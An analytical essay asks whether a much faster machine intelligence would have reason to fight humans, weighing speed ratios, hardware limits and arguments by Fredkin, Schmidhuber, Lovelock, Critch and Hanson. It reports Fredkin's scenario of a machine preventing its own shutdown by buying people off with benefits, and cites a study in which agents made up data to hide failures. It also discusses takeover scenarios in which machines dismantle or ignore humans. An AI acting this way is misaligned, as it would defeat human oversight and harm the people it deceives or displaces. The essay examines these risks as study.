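# Would a Much Faster Machine Intelligence Have Reason to Wage War on Humans?

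## The argument that fast machines would have no quarrel with humans

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a machine that thinks much faster than people would have any reason to wage war on them. The machine they discuss is usually a *superintelligence*, which greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its advantage may lie in speed or in quality of thought. Writers who stress speed imagine machines that think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person.

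Some of these writers expect peace because machines would not need food or breathable air, people have no use for most of what a computer runs on, and humans would seem almost motionless to a mind that fast. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, compared humans in that position to plants. Critics reply that people and machines both run on energy, are made of matter, and would start out on the same planet. Humans could also threaten a machine's plans, for instance by trying to switch it off, and a machine's goals could conflict with human ones in ways that have little to do with resources.

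People disagree partly about facts, such as how much of the Earth a machine economy would use. But much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask whether the machines would fight us and others ask whether we would survive them, and writers often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

### Terms

*War* means large-scale, sustained violence between parties, each pursuing a goal against the other's resistance. For example, Bolivia and Paraguay fought a war from 1932 to 1935 over the Chaco, a dry plain that both claimed. Because war requires resistance, a population that cannot resist, or never learns what is happening to it, can die out without a war.

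*Incidental destruction* is harm done to humans as a by-product of pursuing another goal, with no aim of defeating them. For example, engineers who fill a reservoir drown the voles in the valley without any hostility toward them.

*Indifference* means placing no value, positive or negative, on whether humans live. A machine that is indifferent to humans could still harm them, just as most drivers hit midges without aiming at them or braking for them.

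A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. If someone buys a train ticket to hear an orchestra in another city, hearing the music is the final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. A machine might have no final goal that concerns humans and still have an instrumental goal that harms them.

A resource is *contested* when two parties want it and one party's use leaves less for the other. If two farms irrigate from the same small river in August, its water is a contested resource. Both farmers also need the air over their farms, but it is not contested because neither can breathe enough to leave the other short.

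### Where the argument comes from

The fear of a war with machines is older than the computer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler urged humans to strike first and destroy every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, includes that passage along with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human but one. It also includes Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), whose machines want nothing that humans own. They have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm, and they carry out those orders by interfering in everything people do and lobotomizing those who resist.

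Edward Fredkin, an early computer scientist at MIT, gave the most vivid picture of the gap in speed. He had no doubt that thinking machines would come. *Remembering Ed Fredkin* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes him from 1977 comparing AI with flight, since people can fly without understanding feathers. This was a bold view for its time. The computer that people at MIT realistically hoped for around 1980 had 8 megabytes of memory and cost about $500,000. Greenspun, then an undergraduate, told Fredkin that AI research was pointless on machines so far short of what it would need.

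In McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), Fredkin imagines two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, that sit right next to each other so that they can exchange as much as possible. A human walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what the two are talking about. Sam answers "Things in general", because it has no way of telling a human more than that. Fredkin guessed that between the first knock and the last letter of the word "about", Sam would have said more to George than all the people who have ever lived have said. He expected very little conversation between machines and people, unless the machines condescended to discuss something that interests us.

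The scene's numbers are extreme if taken literally. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived and that each spoke ten million sentences. Sam would have to get through 10<sup>18</sup> sentences in the roughly two seconds a human needs for one. Its *speed ratio*, meaning how many times faster a machine mind thinks than a human, would then be about 10<sup>18</sup>, a trillion times larger than the ratio of a million that other writers treat as extreme. (Sam could manage with a lower ratio if it talked to George over very many channels at once, which a wide enough connection might allow.) But the scene does not depend on the exaggeration. At a ratio of a million, a two-second question takes up 23 days of Sam's thinking, and it is hard to imagine anyone staying interested in a conversation at that pace.

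Fredkin still thought people had reason to worry. He told McCorduck that artificial intelligences with independent goals would come whatever anyone did, though he allowed that there might be some way to postpone or even avoid this. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than you as a slave. He did not trust the off switch either, because a machine that smart could make sure that nobody pulled the plug "regardless of its real motives", perhaps by giving people a few benefits, such as the cure for some disease. He complained that his colleagues got annoyed when he brought these things up.

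Fredkin's remark about the plug is hard to reconcile with his story of Sam and George, which describes machines too fast to talk to us. If a machine has to take steps to stay switched on, it has a reason to pay attention to people, and might have to manage them, however dull it finds them. Fredkin does not say why the machine's real motives would make no difference, but one plausible reason is that a machine will probably need to be running to get whatever it wants.

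Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, argues that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs, and less in humans, frogs or ants. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with a Boston Consulting Group partner, he reasons that most beings attend mainly to others like themselves because those are the ones they can collaborate or compete with. Politicians, for example, are mostly interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He adds that being smarter than ants does not make people kill them, and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people.

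The comparison with ants is a good reply to the idea that intelligence brings hostility with it, since hardly anyone who builds a house is at war with ants. But the total weight of ants is a poor measure of how safe an individual ant is, because it doesn't reflect what happens to the nests under a building site. Ants also succeed partly because they are small, numerous and able to live in the gaps that human building leaves, and it isn't obvious that people would do as well in the gaps that machines leave.

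Schmidhuber has also made a prediction that seems to be the opposite. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he expects AIs to be fascinated by humans until they understand life and civilization. He bases this on "artificial curiosity", his name for building systems that seek out experiences from which they can learn something new. Once people have nothing left to teach them, he expects the AIs to turn to their own kind and move to where the resources are. He says space has a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, which is about right, since the planet receives roughly one part in two billion of the sun's output. He therefore expects the machines to emigrate and have very little to do with humans.

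The two predictions are compatible if they describe different periods, with curiosity first and indifference later. But the AIs would then be most interested in people while still living among them, and that interest might not keep people safe. Biologists are interested in frogs and still dissect them. Children who find ants interesting may still burn them with a lens, an example Schmidhuber himself mentions in the same interview, where he says that parents have to teach them not to.

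Schmidhuber also says that people should fear someone who shares their goals when they have to fight for those goals. By sharing a goal he means wanting the same thing, which can lead two people to start a family together or to go to war. This is close to the idea of a contested resource. It is also the most testable part of his view, since it implies that people should start to worry if machines turn out to want the same things people do.

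A 2011 email interview with Schmidhuber, XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, suggests that some machines might have a quarrel with humans. He put the probability that badly done AI would wipe out humanity at "Low for the next few months". He then quoted one of his own papers, in which he predicted that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal its user plugs in, users will give such AIs all sorts of goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans". He wrote that physical law and the available resources will determine which of these AIs multiply and come to dominate the others.

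That describes competition over resources, and it depends heavily on the AIs emigrating. If AIs compete with one another for energy and matter, an AI that leaves the nearest supplies untouched because their inhabitants don't interest it falls behind one that uses those supplies. organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber* reproduces remarks in which he describes AIs starting in the biosphere and spreading through the solar system, then the galaxy and the rest of the visible universe. Perhaps the machines would disturb the biosphere little, but he offers his account as a forecast in conversation and gives no argument for it.

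In his essay "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias", Željko Švedić starts with the question of why anyone fights. The bias in his title is the habit of imagining machines with human needs and quarrels. He sets two conditions for a conflict: the parties must be after scarce resources, and the prize must be worth more than the fight. Two herds at a shrinking waterhole are competing for a scarce resource, but they will not fight if the likely injuries are worse than a walk to the next waterhole. Švedić thinks people and machines would have no scarce resource worth fighting over, mainly because they would thrive in different places (he compares their habitats in a table), so he rejects the familiar story of a machine war. His conditions are useful even to readers who reject his conclusion, because they show what a critic would have to find, which is a scarce resource that both sides want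 and that is worth fighting for.

A related argument for peace concerns the desire for dominance rather than needs. Shermer (2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker's point is that evolution may have given human males a taste for dominance, but intelligence doesn't require it. He is surely right that a machine need not have conquest as a final goal, but his argument doesn't address instrumental goals. Fredkin's machine, for example, protects its plug without any wish to depose its masters.

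### The four premises

Švedić's conditions, the claim about separate needs and the claim about speed combine into one argument:

1. A rational agent starts a fight only over a contested resource that is worth more to it than the fight would cost.
2. Machines and humans need different things.
3. Whatever both of them need is so abundant, or so cheap for the machine to leave alone, that it is not worth a fight.
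4. Humans are too slow to matter to the machine as rivals or as threats.

Therefore a much faster machine intelligence would have no reason to wage war on humans.

Machines and humans both use energy and matter, so premise 2 can be only mostly true, and premise 3 is needed to cover the needs they share. Machines might still want things on Earth, but defenders of the argument only need to show that the machines could get those things as easily somewhere else, or could do without them.

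The argument includes premise 4 because people also fight out of fear. A government may attack a neighbour whose land it does not want because it expects the neighbour to attack first. If "resource" is read narrowly, premise 1 rules out such wars and is false, because such an attack can be rational. A more charitable reading counts the machine's own security and its freedom to carry out its plans as resources. Premise 1 is then hard to deny, but mostly because it means little more than that rational agents fight when they benefit from it, so the argument has to rely on the other three premises.

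There is also a tension between the premises about cost and about speed. Write *V* for what the machine would gain by taking something from humans, over and above what it could get without a fight, and *C* for what the taking would cost it. By Švedić's second condition the machine fights only if

*V* > *C*.

Suppose that *V*, the gain from fighting, is one ten-thousandth of everything the machine could ever achieve. If humans can resist enough to make *C*, the loss from fighting, one thousandth, the machine would be worse off for fighting. But if humans are so slow that they can hardly respond and *C* falls to one millionth, the gain is a hundred times the loss. Slowness gives the machine less reason to attack people out of fear, but it also makes them easier to attack for any other reason. A defender of the argument therefore can't simply treat human helplessness as reassuring, because the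 more helpless people are, the closer to zero *V* has to be for the argument to hold.

Schmidhuber's sunlight example shows how *V* might be very small. If a machine can collect energy in space almost as easily as on the ground, the Earth's share of sunlight is worth only the effort it saves. That effort depends on rockets, launch costs and how soon the machine wants the energy, so it can't be determined by reasoning about minds and their interests.

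The argument also covers only the machine's reasons for war, and humans could start one. Butler wanted to in the age of steam engines, and the humans in Fredkin's remarks are already prepared to unplug the machine. A machine with no reason to begin a war might acquire one by being attacked or by expecting an attack. Premise 4 is meant to exclude this, but it does so only if humans are too slow to do real damage. Their slowness in conversation doesn't show that they are, because a person with access to a power station can do damage however much faster the machine is.

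### Why "no war" does not mean "safe"

Suppose all four premises are true, and machines build factories across the planet. The machines have no use for oxygen, and nobody is fighting over it, but their chemical plants change the air until people can no longer breathe it. The humans are no threat, and they may not understand what is happening until it is too late to resist. Everyone dies, although there was no war and no reason for one. The premises don't exclude this kind of incidental destruction, because they cover only what a machine would fight for, not the harm it might cause as a side effect of other activities.

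Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would not exterminate humans as people suppose the Neanderthals were exterminated, but he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. On Guam, for example, brown tree snakes arrived around the middle of the twentieth century, probably as stowaways in military cargo, and wiped out most of the native forest birds. The people who shipped the cargo had no quarrel with the birds and wanted nothing from them.

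Premise 3 includes the idea that a machine could leave some things alone with little sacrifice, but this does not show that it would spare humans. A machine that is indifferent in the strict sense puts no value on human lives, so it would not make even a tiny sacrifice to preserve them. The losses it would suffer in a fight give it a reason to hold back only if people can resist. If they can't, the ease of sparing them is not by itself a reason to do so. To get from "no reason for war" to "humans are safe", the argument needs a further premise, either that the machine gives some weight to human survival or that its activities happen to leave intact what humans need to live.

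A person can consistently doubt that machines would be hostile and still fear them. Daniel Burfoot, one of the readers who answered XiXiDu's questions in the comments, thought it highly unlikely that an unfriendly AI would be actively malicious, but he also put the chance of human extinction, given badly done AI, at 40%. The figure is one commenter's guess and deserves little weight as a forecast.

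The inference also fails in the other direction. Parties with a reason for war might still prefer to settle, and most wars leave both sides in existence, as the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay did.

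## How much faster a machine mind could be

Whether humans would be too slow to matter to a machine mind depends on how much faster it thinks. A mind only ten times faster than a person would find people tiresome but could still talk with them. Lovelock put the speed ratio at 10,000, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested that it could eventually reach 10 million. Both figures come from comparing parts of a brain with parts of a computer, not from measuring the speed of thought.

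### Where the quoted ratios come from

In *James Lovelock*, a Science Focus interview from the eve of his hundredth birthday, Lovelock says that signals travel about 10,000 times faster along copper wire than along the brain's neurons. He expects future machine beings to think and act about 10,000 times faster than people, and says people are faster than plants by roughly the same factor.

Real wires are much faster than that. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of *ems*, computer models of particular human brains. His chapter *Scales* puts nerve signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second and signals in circuit boards at about half the speed of light, so the circuit-board signals are between one million and 300 million times faster. *James Lovelock at 100*, which reproduces some of Lovelock's own text, gives a different basis for his number: machines could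 in theory think a million times faster, but in practice would think about 10,000 times faster. Lovelock therefore seems to have taken a physical ratio and divided it by 100 to allow for practical limits, and the 100 looks like a guess.

Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, recalls first sensing that he was alive in his second year, and supposes that a newly built machine would reach that point in about an hour. This is consistent with his speed ratio of 10,000, at which a machine would do a little over a year of human thinking in an hour.

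Critch's figure of 10 million compares how fast transistors can switch with how fast neurons can fire. A reader wondered where the number came from and was told it was probably one billion switches a second, a modest rate for a modern chip, divided by 100 firings a second for a neuron. The neuron rate is uncertain, and another reader put it at about 1,000 firings a second for the fastest neurons and about one for a typical neuron. Those rates would make the ratio anywhere from a million to a billion.

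### Why switching speed is not thinking speed

A neuron combines signals from thousands of other cells before it fires, while a transistor only turns on or off. A computer that imitates a neuron needs many switchings to work out what the neuron would do next. If *T* is the time a real neuron takes to react, *t* is the length of one circuit cycle and *k* is the number of cycles the computer needs per firing, then

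speed ratio = *T* / (*k* × *t*).

In *Scales*, Hanson takes 20 milliseconds for *T* and the fastest switching time then known, one and a half trillionths of a second, for *t*. He supposes that a program could compute a firing in 10,000 cycles, which gives a ratio of about a million. The same program on a chip with a billion cycles a second gives only 2,000. The formula gives Critch's 10 million if *T* is 10 milliseconds, *t* is a billionth of a second and *k* is 1, which assumes that one transistor switching once could compute a firing.

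The formula also assumes that every neuron has its own circuit. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each circuit has to handle a thousand of them in turn, the ratio falls from 2,000 to 2.

A machine mind need not imitate neurons. It might reach the same conclusion in far fewer steps than a brain, or in far more, and switching speed doesn't determine which. One of Critch's readers pointed out that the best image-recognition models of the time struggled to process even 60 frames a second, and thought a ratio of 100 much more believable. Another suggested a design that would have no single speed ratio, in which a machine keeps most of its thinking slow and runs a few small, urgent skills very fast, much as a fly's tiny brain reacts quickly enough to dodge a hand.

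### What the ratios mean, and how far signals can travel

The table converts calendar time into subjective time, which is measured by how much thinking a mind gets done. The last column converts the 67 milliseconds that light takes to travel halfway around the Earth.

| Speed ratio | One second | One day | Light signal half-way round the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days | 0.7 seconds |
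| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 3.3 months | 7 seconds |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 1.1 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 11 minutes |
| 1 million | 12 days | 2,700 years | 19 hours |
| 10 million | 116 days | 27,000 years | nearly 8 days |

People start to look like statues well before the bottom of the table. Critch illustrates the gap with slow-motion footage of people on a railway platform, which he describes as slowed by about 100 times. A reader worked out that the real figure is probably 26, because the camera seems to have filmed 1,300 frames a second and the video plays 50. (The train in it would otherwise have stopped in just over a second.)

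The delays in the last column limit how large a fast mind can be. At a ratio of 10,000, a message between two machines on opposite sides of the planet would seem to them to take about as long as one between Earth and Mars takes for us. At 10 million, it would seem to take as long as a letter from Liverpool to New York took by Victorian steamship.

The parts of one mind have to exchange signals too. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, and a nerve signal travelling at a moderate speed of 15 metres a second crosses it in 10 milliseconds. An electronic signal covers about 1,500 kilometres in that time. If a machine thinks faster than a brain, its signals must cross it in proportionally less time to keep its parts as well coordinated, so its width can be at most 1,500 kilometres divided by the speed ratio. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a brain could be up to 150 metres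 wide, the size of a large building, but one that thinks 10 million times faster could be no more than 15 centimetres wide.

Today's hardware is far from fitting in that space. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips built to run AI models very fast, in which a signal takes 350 nanoseconds to get from one chip to another. A mind running 10 million times faster than a human mind would experience each hop as a wait of 3.5 seconds. Even a fairly small model needs about 62 of these chips.

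Conversation can tolerate longer delays, but it still limits how far apart fast minds can be. Hanson estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. At 10 million times human speed, the limit would be 1.5 metres. A machine that fast must either be very compact or consist of parts that work mostly alone, and if it covered the planet it would be more like many minds writing to each other than a single mind.

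### What speed costs

The power that an ordinary chip uses for switching rises with its clock rate *f* and with the square of its voltage *V*:

power ∝ *V*² × *f*.

Doubling the clock rate at the same voltage doubles the power and halves the time a job takes, so each operation uses the same energy as before. But faster switching usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to double along with the clock rate, the chip draws eight times the power and each operation uses four times the energy.

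Hanson's ems mostly avoid this penalty because a brain does so many things in parallel. An em's owner can double its speed by buying twice as many circuits and having each one simulate half as many neurons at the same clock speed. Hanson therefore expects the cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed. However, AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a faster em needs more computing power but about the same memory, so slowing an em down stops saving money once memory is most of the cost. At the fast end, once the neurons can't be divided among more circuits, only faster circuits can increase an em's speed, and each further increase costs more than the last.

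Even if power use rose only in proportion to speed, a fast machine mind would need a lot of power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought would draw 200 kilowatts at 10,000 times human speed and 200 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, at 10 million times. The slower machine could spread its heat over a building, but the signal limit would confine the faster one to a space the size of a head, where each litre would produce hundreds of times as much heat as a litre of a nuclear reactor's core.

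The two limits compound. Ten times the speed means ten times the heat in a thousandth of the volume, so each litre has to shed 10,000 times as much heat. Going from 10,000 times to 10 million times is therefore much harder than it sounds, and would need hardware that wastes far less energy than a brain does.

Reversible computing might provide some of that. Ordinary chips turn energy into heat whenever they discard information, and a reversible computer avoids most of this loss by keeping enough information to run its steps backwards. But it saves energy only if it runs slowly. *Hannah Earley* (2025), an article about a researcher in the field, reports that Earley calculated exactly how the heat falls as the computer slows down. In the simplest case, the energy lost per operation is proportional to speed, so twice as many chips running at half the speed do the same work and lose half as much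 energy.

Hanson expects ems to use this kind of hardware and to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. Running a chip faster spreads its rent over more operations, so rent per operation is proportional to 1/*f*, while the energy lost per operation is proportional to *f*. The sum of the two costs is lowest when they are equal, which explains the even split. Hanson's cities must still remove a lot of heat. Cooling pipes fill about half their volume and may carry ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out.

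An economy that pays for its energy therefore has a reason to run many slower minds instead of a few extremely fast ones. Hanson thinks a million times human speed is feasible, but his typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

Companies already charge extra for speed. According to Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026), the fast mode that Anthropic launched in February 2026 generates text 2.5 times as fast. The programmer Simon Willison listed its prices that month, and for long inputs they were six times the standard ones. That increase is steeper than Hanson's proportional rule, but it is weak evidence about physical cost because prices also reflect profit and scarcity.

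### How fast current models are

AI models produce text in *tokens*, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, which allows a rough comparison between human speech and a model's output.

| System (2026) | Tokens per second | Times faster than speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | about 90 | 27 |
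| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 470 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 chips | 3,431 | 1,000 |

The first and third rows come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of early November. The second comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), and the fourth from a test reported by Tom's Hardware. That test used a small model, and the machine served one request at a time, which makes it look faster. Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second in its own demonstration, which would be 3,300 times the speed of speech.

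Until recently, very fast models were much less capable. The fastest model scored on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index produces 428 tokens a second but scores 14, while the leading model scores 60. That trade-off is weakening. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), written for the chipmaker Cerebras, reports that the company's hardware reaches 750 tokens a second without any loss of quality. By October, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra also had a mode up to eight times faster than its standard one, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

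Producing text quickly isn't the same as thinking quickly. On its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 took over ten minutes to begin its answer. It presumably spent most of that time reasoning in text, which at 94 tokens a second comes to more than 40,000 words. A person might settle the same question using far fewer words, or none.

Timing whole tasks avoids this problem and gives lower ratios. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 people for 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to *agents*, AI systems that carry out work by operating software. The agents took 88 to 97 percent less time, making them roughly 8 to 29 times faster, but they did worse work and sometimes made up data to hide what they couldn't do.

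*AgentTime* (2026) asked newer models to predict how long they and a skilled human would each need to finish a task. The models predicted that they would be no faster on short tasks and about ten times faster on long ones. In an extreme case, the prediction was 480 minutes for the model and 240,000 for the human, or 500 times as long. Measured performance seems to show the opposite pattern. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that agents often finish simple tasks sooner than humans but fall behind as tasks get harder. Perhaps the models' predictions leave out the time they would spend stuck.

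A model's "time horizon" doesn't show how fast the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the term refers to how long a task takes humans.

At the low end, a machine works at about human speed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who used a browser assistant called CowPilot. On an average standard task, the agent took 93 seconds and the person intervened for another 24. Users were neutral about whether it had saved them time.

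These measurements support a ratio between 1 and about 30 for finished work, and between about 30 and 1,000 for producing text. They don't rule out 10,000 for future machines, but they don't suggest that current machines are close to it. A company can also run a million copies of a model at once, which multiplies the total amount of thinking but doesn't make any copy faster. A million copies at a ratio of 10 would do ten million years of thinking in a year, but people would still seem slow to each copy, not motionless.

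### Thinking faster than the world moves

A machine's speed advantage is smaller on tasks than on text partly because an agent has to wait for things other than its own thinking. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how quickly agents complete everyday jobs on a desktop computer and gives a human reference time of 112 seconds. Astra generated about 1,600 tokens per job, which takes 16 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Generating text instantly would save those 16 seconds, but the agent would still have to wait for programs to open and pages to load.

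The same arithmetic applies to larger projects. Suppose a project takes a human team 90 days of thinking and 10 days of laboratory work. A machine with a speed ratio of 10,000 finishes the thinking in 13 minutes, but the laboratory work still takes 10 days, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster. OpenAI describes a mild case. Its researchers often run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. With text arriving up to 14 times faster, OpenAI expects them to fit several rounds into a working day.

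Critch imagines machines that, for a year, make decisions and take actions 10 million times faster than people, and infers that they might take the nearly motionless humans apart for materials. Several readers objected to the word "actions". A pilot who thinks 100 times faster doesn't make a drone fly 100 times faster, and flying it at that speed would take at least 10,000 times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of velocity. Any step that relies on a person runs at human speed. One reader added that fast thinking is little use to a machine that doesn't know what people are planning, and that people could hide their plans by meeting somewhere without electronics.

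Readers made several good replies. One asked people to picture a war or a business rivalry in which one side has a very secure meeting room but gets only four days a year, so the room wouldn't help much. Others pointed out that a fast machine could give thousands of people its full attention at once, check every sentence before saying it, and use those conversations to hire people to do physical work. Machines that found ways to do without slow humans would also outcompete those that kept waiting for them. These replies suggest that a fast mind would be formidable at planning and persuasion, but they don't show that its factories would run any faster.

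Hanson accepts that limit. He estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, but says the ems' speed should add little to this. His estimate comes partly from how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment. An advanced chip also spends about three months in the factory, which is 2,500 subjective years at a ratio of 10,000. A clever machine could shorten some of these waits by designing a better factory or an experiment it needs to run only once, but it would still have to build the better factory at the speed existing equipment allows.

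A faster mind could also use a smaller body, because small things can move back and forth more quickly. Hanson calculates that the natural body for an em at 1,000 times human speed is about a millimetre tall. At 10 million times human speed, the same rule gives a body smaller than most bacteria, so a body can't be made small enough to keep up with the fastest minds.

Distance is harder to overcome. Hanson expects travel across a single city to seem very slow to fast ems, and he thinks this would hugely discourage them from going into space. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's prediction that the machines will emigrate. At a ratio of 10,000, a seven-month flight to Mars lasts almost 6,000 subjective years. A machine could switch itself off for the journey and not notice the time passing, but any rivals that stayed on Earth would have those 6,000 years to think and would already be near the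 factories.

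## Whether slow humans would be ignored

Machines that stayed on Earth would share it with people who seem barely to move. Premise 4 of the argument for peace holds that such people are too slow to matter as rivals or threats. A very fast mind could find people dull and still pay attention to them, just as people look after drains they find dull, so boredom is a weak reason to accept the premise.

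### Humans as plants

In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock describes a coming age of electronic life. He calls the new beings cyborgs, meaning self-sufficient organisms made of engineered materials. He thinks they would probably see people as people see plants, "locked in an extraordinarily slow process of perception and action", and he finds it almost impossible to imagine cyborgs and humans negotiating.

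At his ratio of 10,000, the comparison slightly understates how fast people would seem to move. A person walking at an ordinary pace would appear to cover 0.14 millimetres a second, about as fast as the tip of a small clock's minute hand and over ten times as fast as the fastest bamboo grows. At Critch's ratio of 10 million, the same walker would advance 12 millimetres in a subjective day, not much faster than a lawn grows in spring.

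Lovelock didn't expect the cyborgs to ignore us, however. He told Science Focus that when someone asked him how anyone could be interested in a life form 10,000 times slower than themselves, he wondered why, in that case, people go to Kew Gardens, the botanical garden in London. He also suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit collections of live humans. But this interest may not help the people outside the collection much. Kew has a cycad, *Encephalartos woodii*, that botanists have found only once in the wild, as a single male plant. The species now survives only as copies of that plant in gardens.

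Lovelock expects peace because the cyborgs would need us, at least at first, to help keep the planet cool as the sun brightens. But people contribute mainly intelligence to that task, as he says himself, and the cyborgs would have more of it. In an interview with Powell (2019), *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he allowed that they may not worry about the Earth overheating, because it would seem unbelievably distant to them. Three hundred million years would be three trillion years of their thinking. Powell describes the later stages of Lovelock's forecast as quite possibly deadly for humans.

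Critch draws the opposite conclusion from the same picture, that machines could easily take such slow people apart, perhaps for biofuel or carbon. He adds that human civilisation doesn't show much regard for plants, wildlife or insects. He has tried the comparison on about 30 people and showed roughly half of them the slow-motion railway footage. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably more time thinking of their own examples of how things could go wrong. But this is evidence about what persuades people, and seeing plants that humans look after might have made them more optimistic.

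Humans could also be easy to take apart without being worth the effort. All the people alive contain about as much carbon as the world's coal mines dig up in a week, so a machine that wanted carbon would have better sources. It would more likely want the land people live on and farm.

The comparison with plants doesn't settle whether Lovelock or Critch is right, because people treat plants in so many different ways. A gardener sows poppies, a wheat farmer sprays them, and hardly anyone notices the ones on a railway embankment. The poppies grow at the same speed in all three places, but people treat them according to what they want from the ground. We can't infer from the speed ratio alone what machines would want from the ground we live on.

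### Slow things that people watch

People pay close attention to many slow processes. Dutch engineers plan their dikes around a sea that rises a few millimetres a year, and railway companies run special trains to spray weeds. Farmers check their fields for erosion that takes decades to ruin them. Governments measure climate change carefully but have still been slow to act on it. Perhaps a slow problem is easier to put off, but slowness doesn't keep people from noticing it.

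Watching something slow also takes little of a fast machine's time. A machine with a speed ratio of 10,000 could give a power station one subjective minute of attention in every calendar minute and use only one ten-thousandth of its time. Or it could leave the job to an ordinary sensor and look only when a reading changed.

The machine would have a good reason to watch people as long as it depended on them. Human crews run and repair the power stations, and human technicians keep the chip factories going. If a station's staff walk out at noon and the generators stop at six, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than people has nearly seven subjective years to prepare, provided it was paying attention at noon. Similarly, farmers know a great deal about wheat because they live off it, even though it grows far too slowly for anyone to see it move.

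Machines would lose this reason to pay attention to humans if they came to run the power stations and factories themselves. They might still have other reasons, such as any danger that people posed to the machines' plans.

Even if the machines did lose interest in people, they would have to stay uninterested for what would seem to them a very long time. Econlib (2016) carries an exchange about this between Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson thought it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans would become the retirees of a world run by ems, his computer models of human brains. Ems might be reluctant to rob or kill people if they shared legal and financial systems with them and kept up social ties. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, which gives many successive generations the chance to turn on humanity. If each of *n* generations has an independent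 chance *p* of doing so, the chance that it happens within the year is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the chance is 0.5 percent per generation and a year contains about a hundred generations, *P* is around 40 percent, which is Caplan's figure. At a ratio of 10,000, with generations of 30 subjective years, there are 333 generations in a year and *P* rises to 81 percent.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the first few generations set up lasting institutions that protect humans, most of the risk comes early and doesn't keep accumulating. But premise 4 then relies on those institutions, because one generation's boredom with people is little evidence of how the next three hundred will behave. Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what might happen after the year or two that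 the age of ems would last.

### Whether the two could talk

Lovelock told Powell that people trying to communicate with cyborgs must be a bit like a dog trying to understand a genius. If so, humans couldn't offer the machines anything, ask them for anything or even understand a warning to get out of the way.

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, thinks that this gets the relationship wrong. People often say that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, and they assume that ants have nothing to offer. Grace lists plenty of jobs that ants could do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, spying and finding leaks in walls. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day and would work for about $5. From the time a colony of meat ants takes to strip a dead bandicoot, she works out that it could clear 70 grams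 a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. (A colony that eats two kilograms a day would finish her 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in a day, not three weeks, so the real colony must be much smaller. That would make the cleaning even cheaper.)

According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. They may also lack the concepts to make a deal or the memory to keep one. She argues that AI could communicate with us, so the comparison fails on the most important point. She concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to machines than ants could be to us.

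But being able to talk doesn't guarantee fair treatment. People communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, but mostly own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. People can also use communication to manipulate. When a beekeeper blows smoke into a hive, the bees respond as if there were a fire and fill up on honey, which makes them less likely to sting. As Grace argues, being able to talk removes one obstacle to a deal, but machines might still gain too little from trade to want one.

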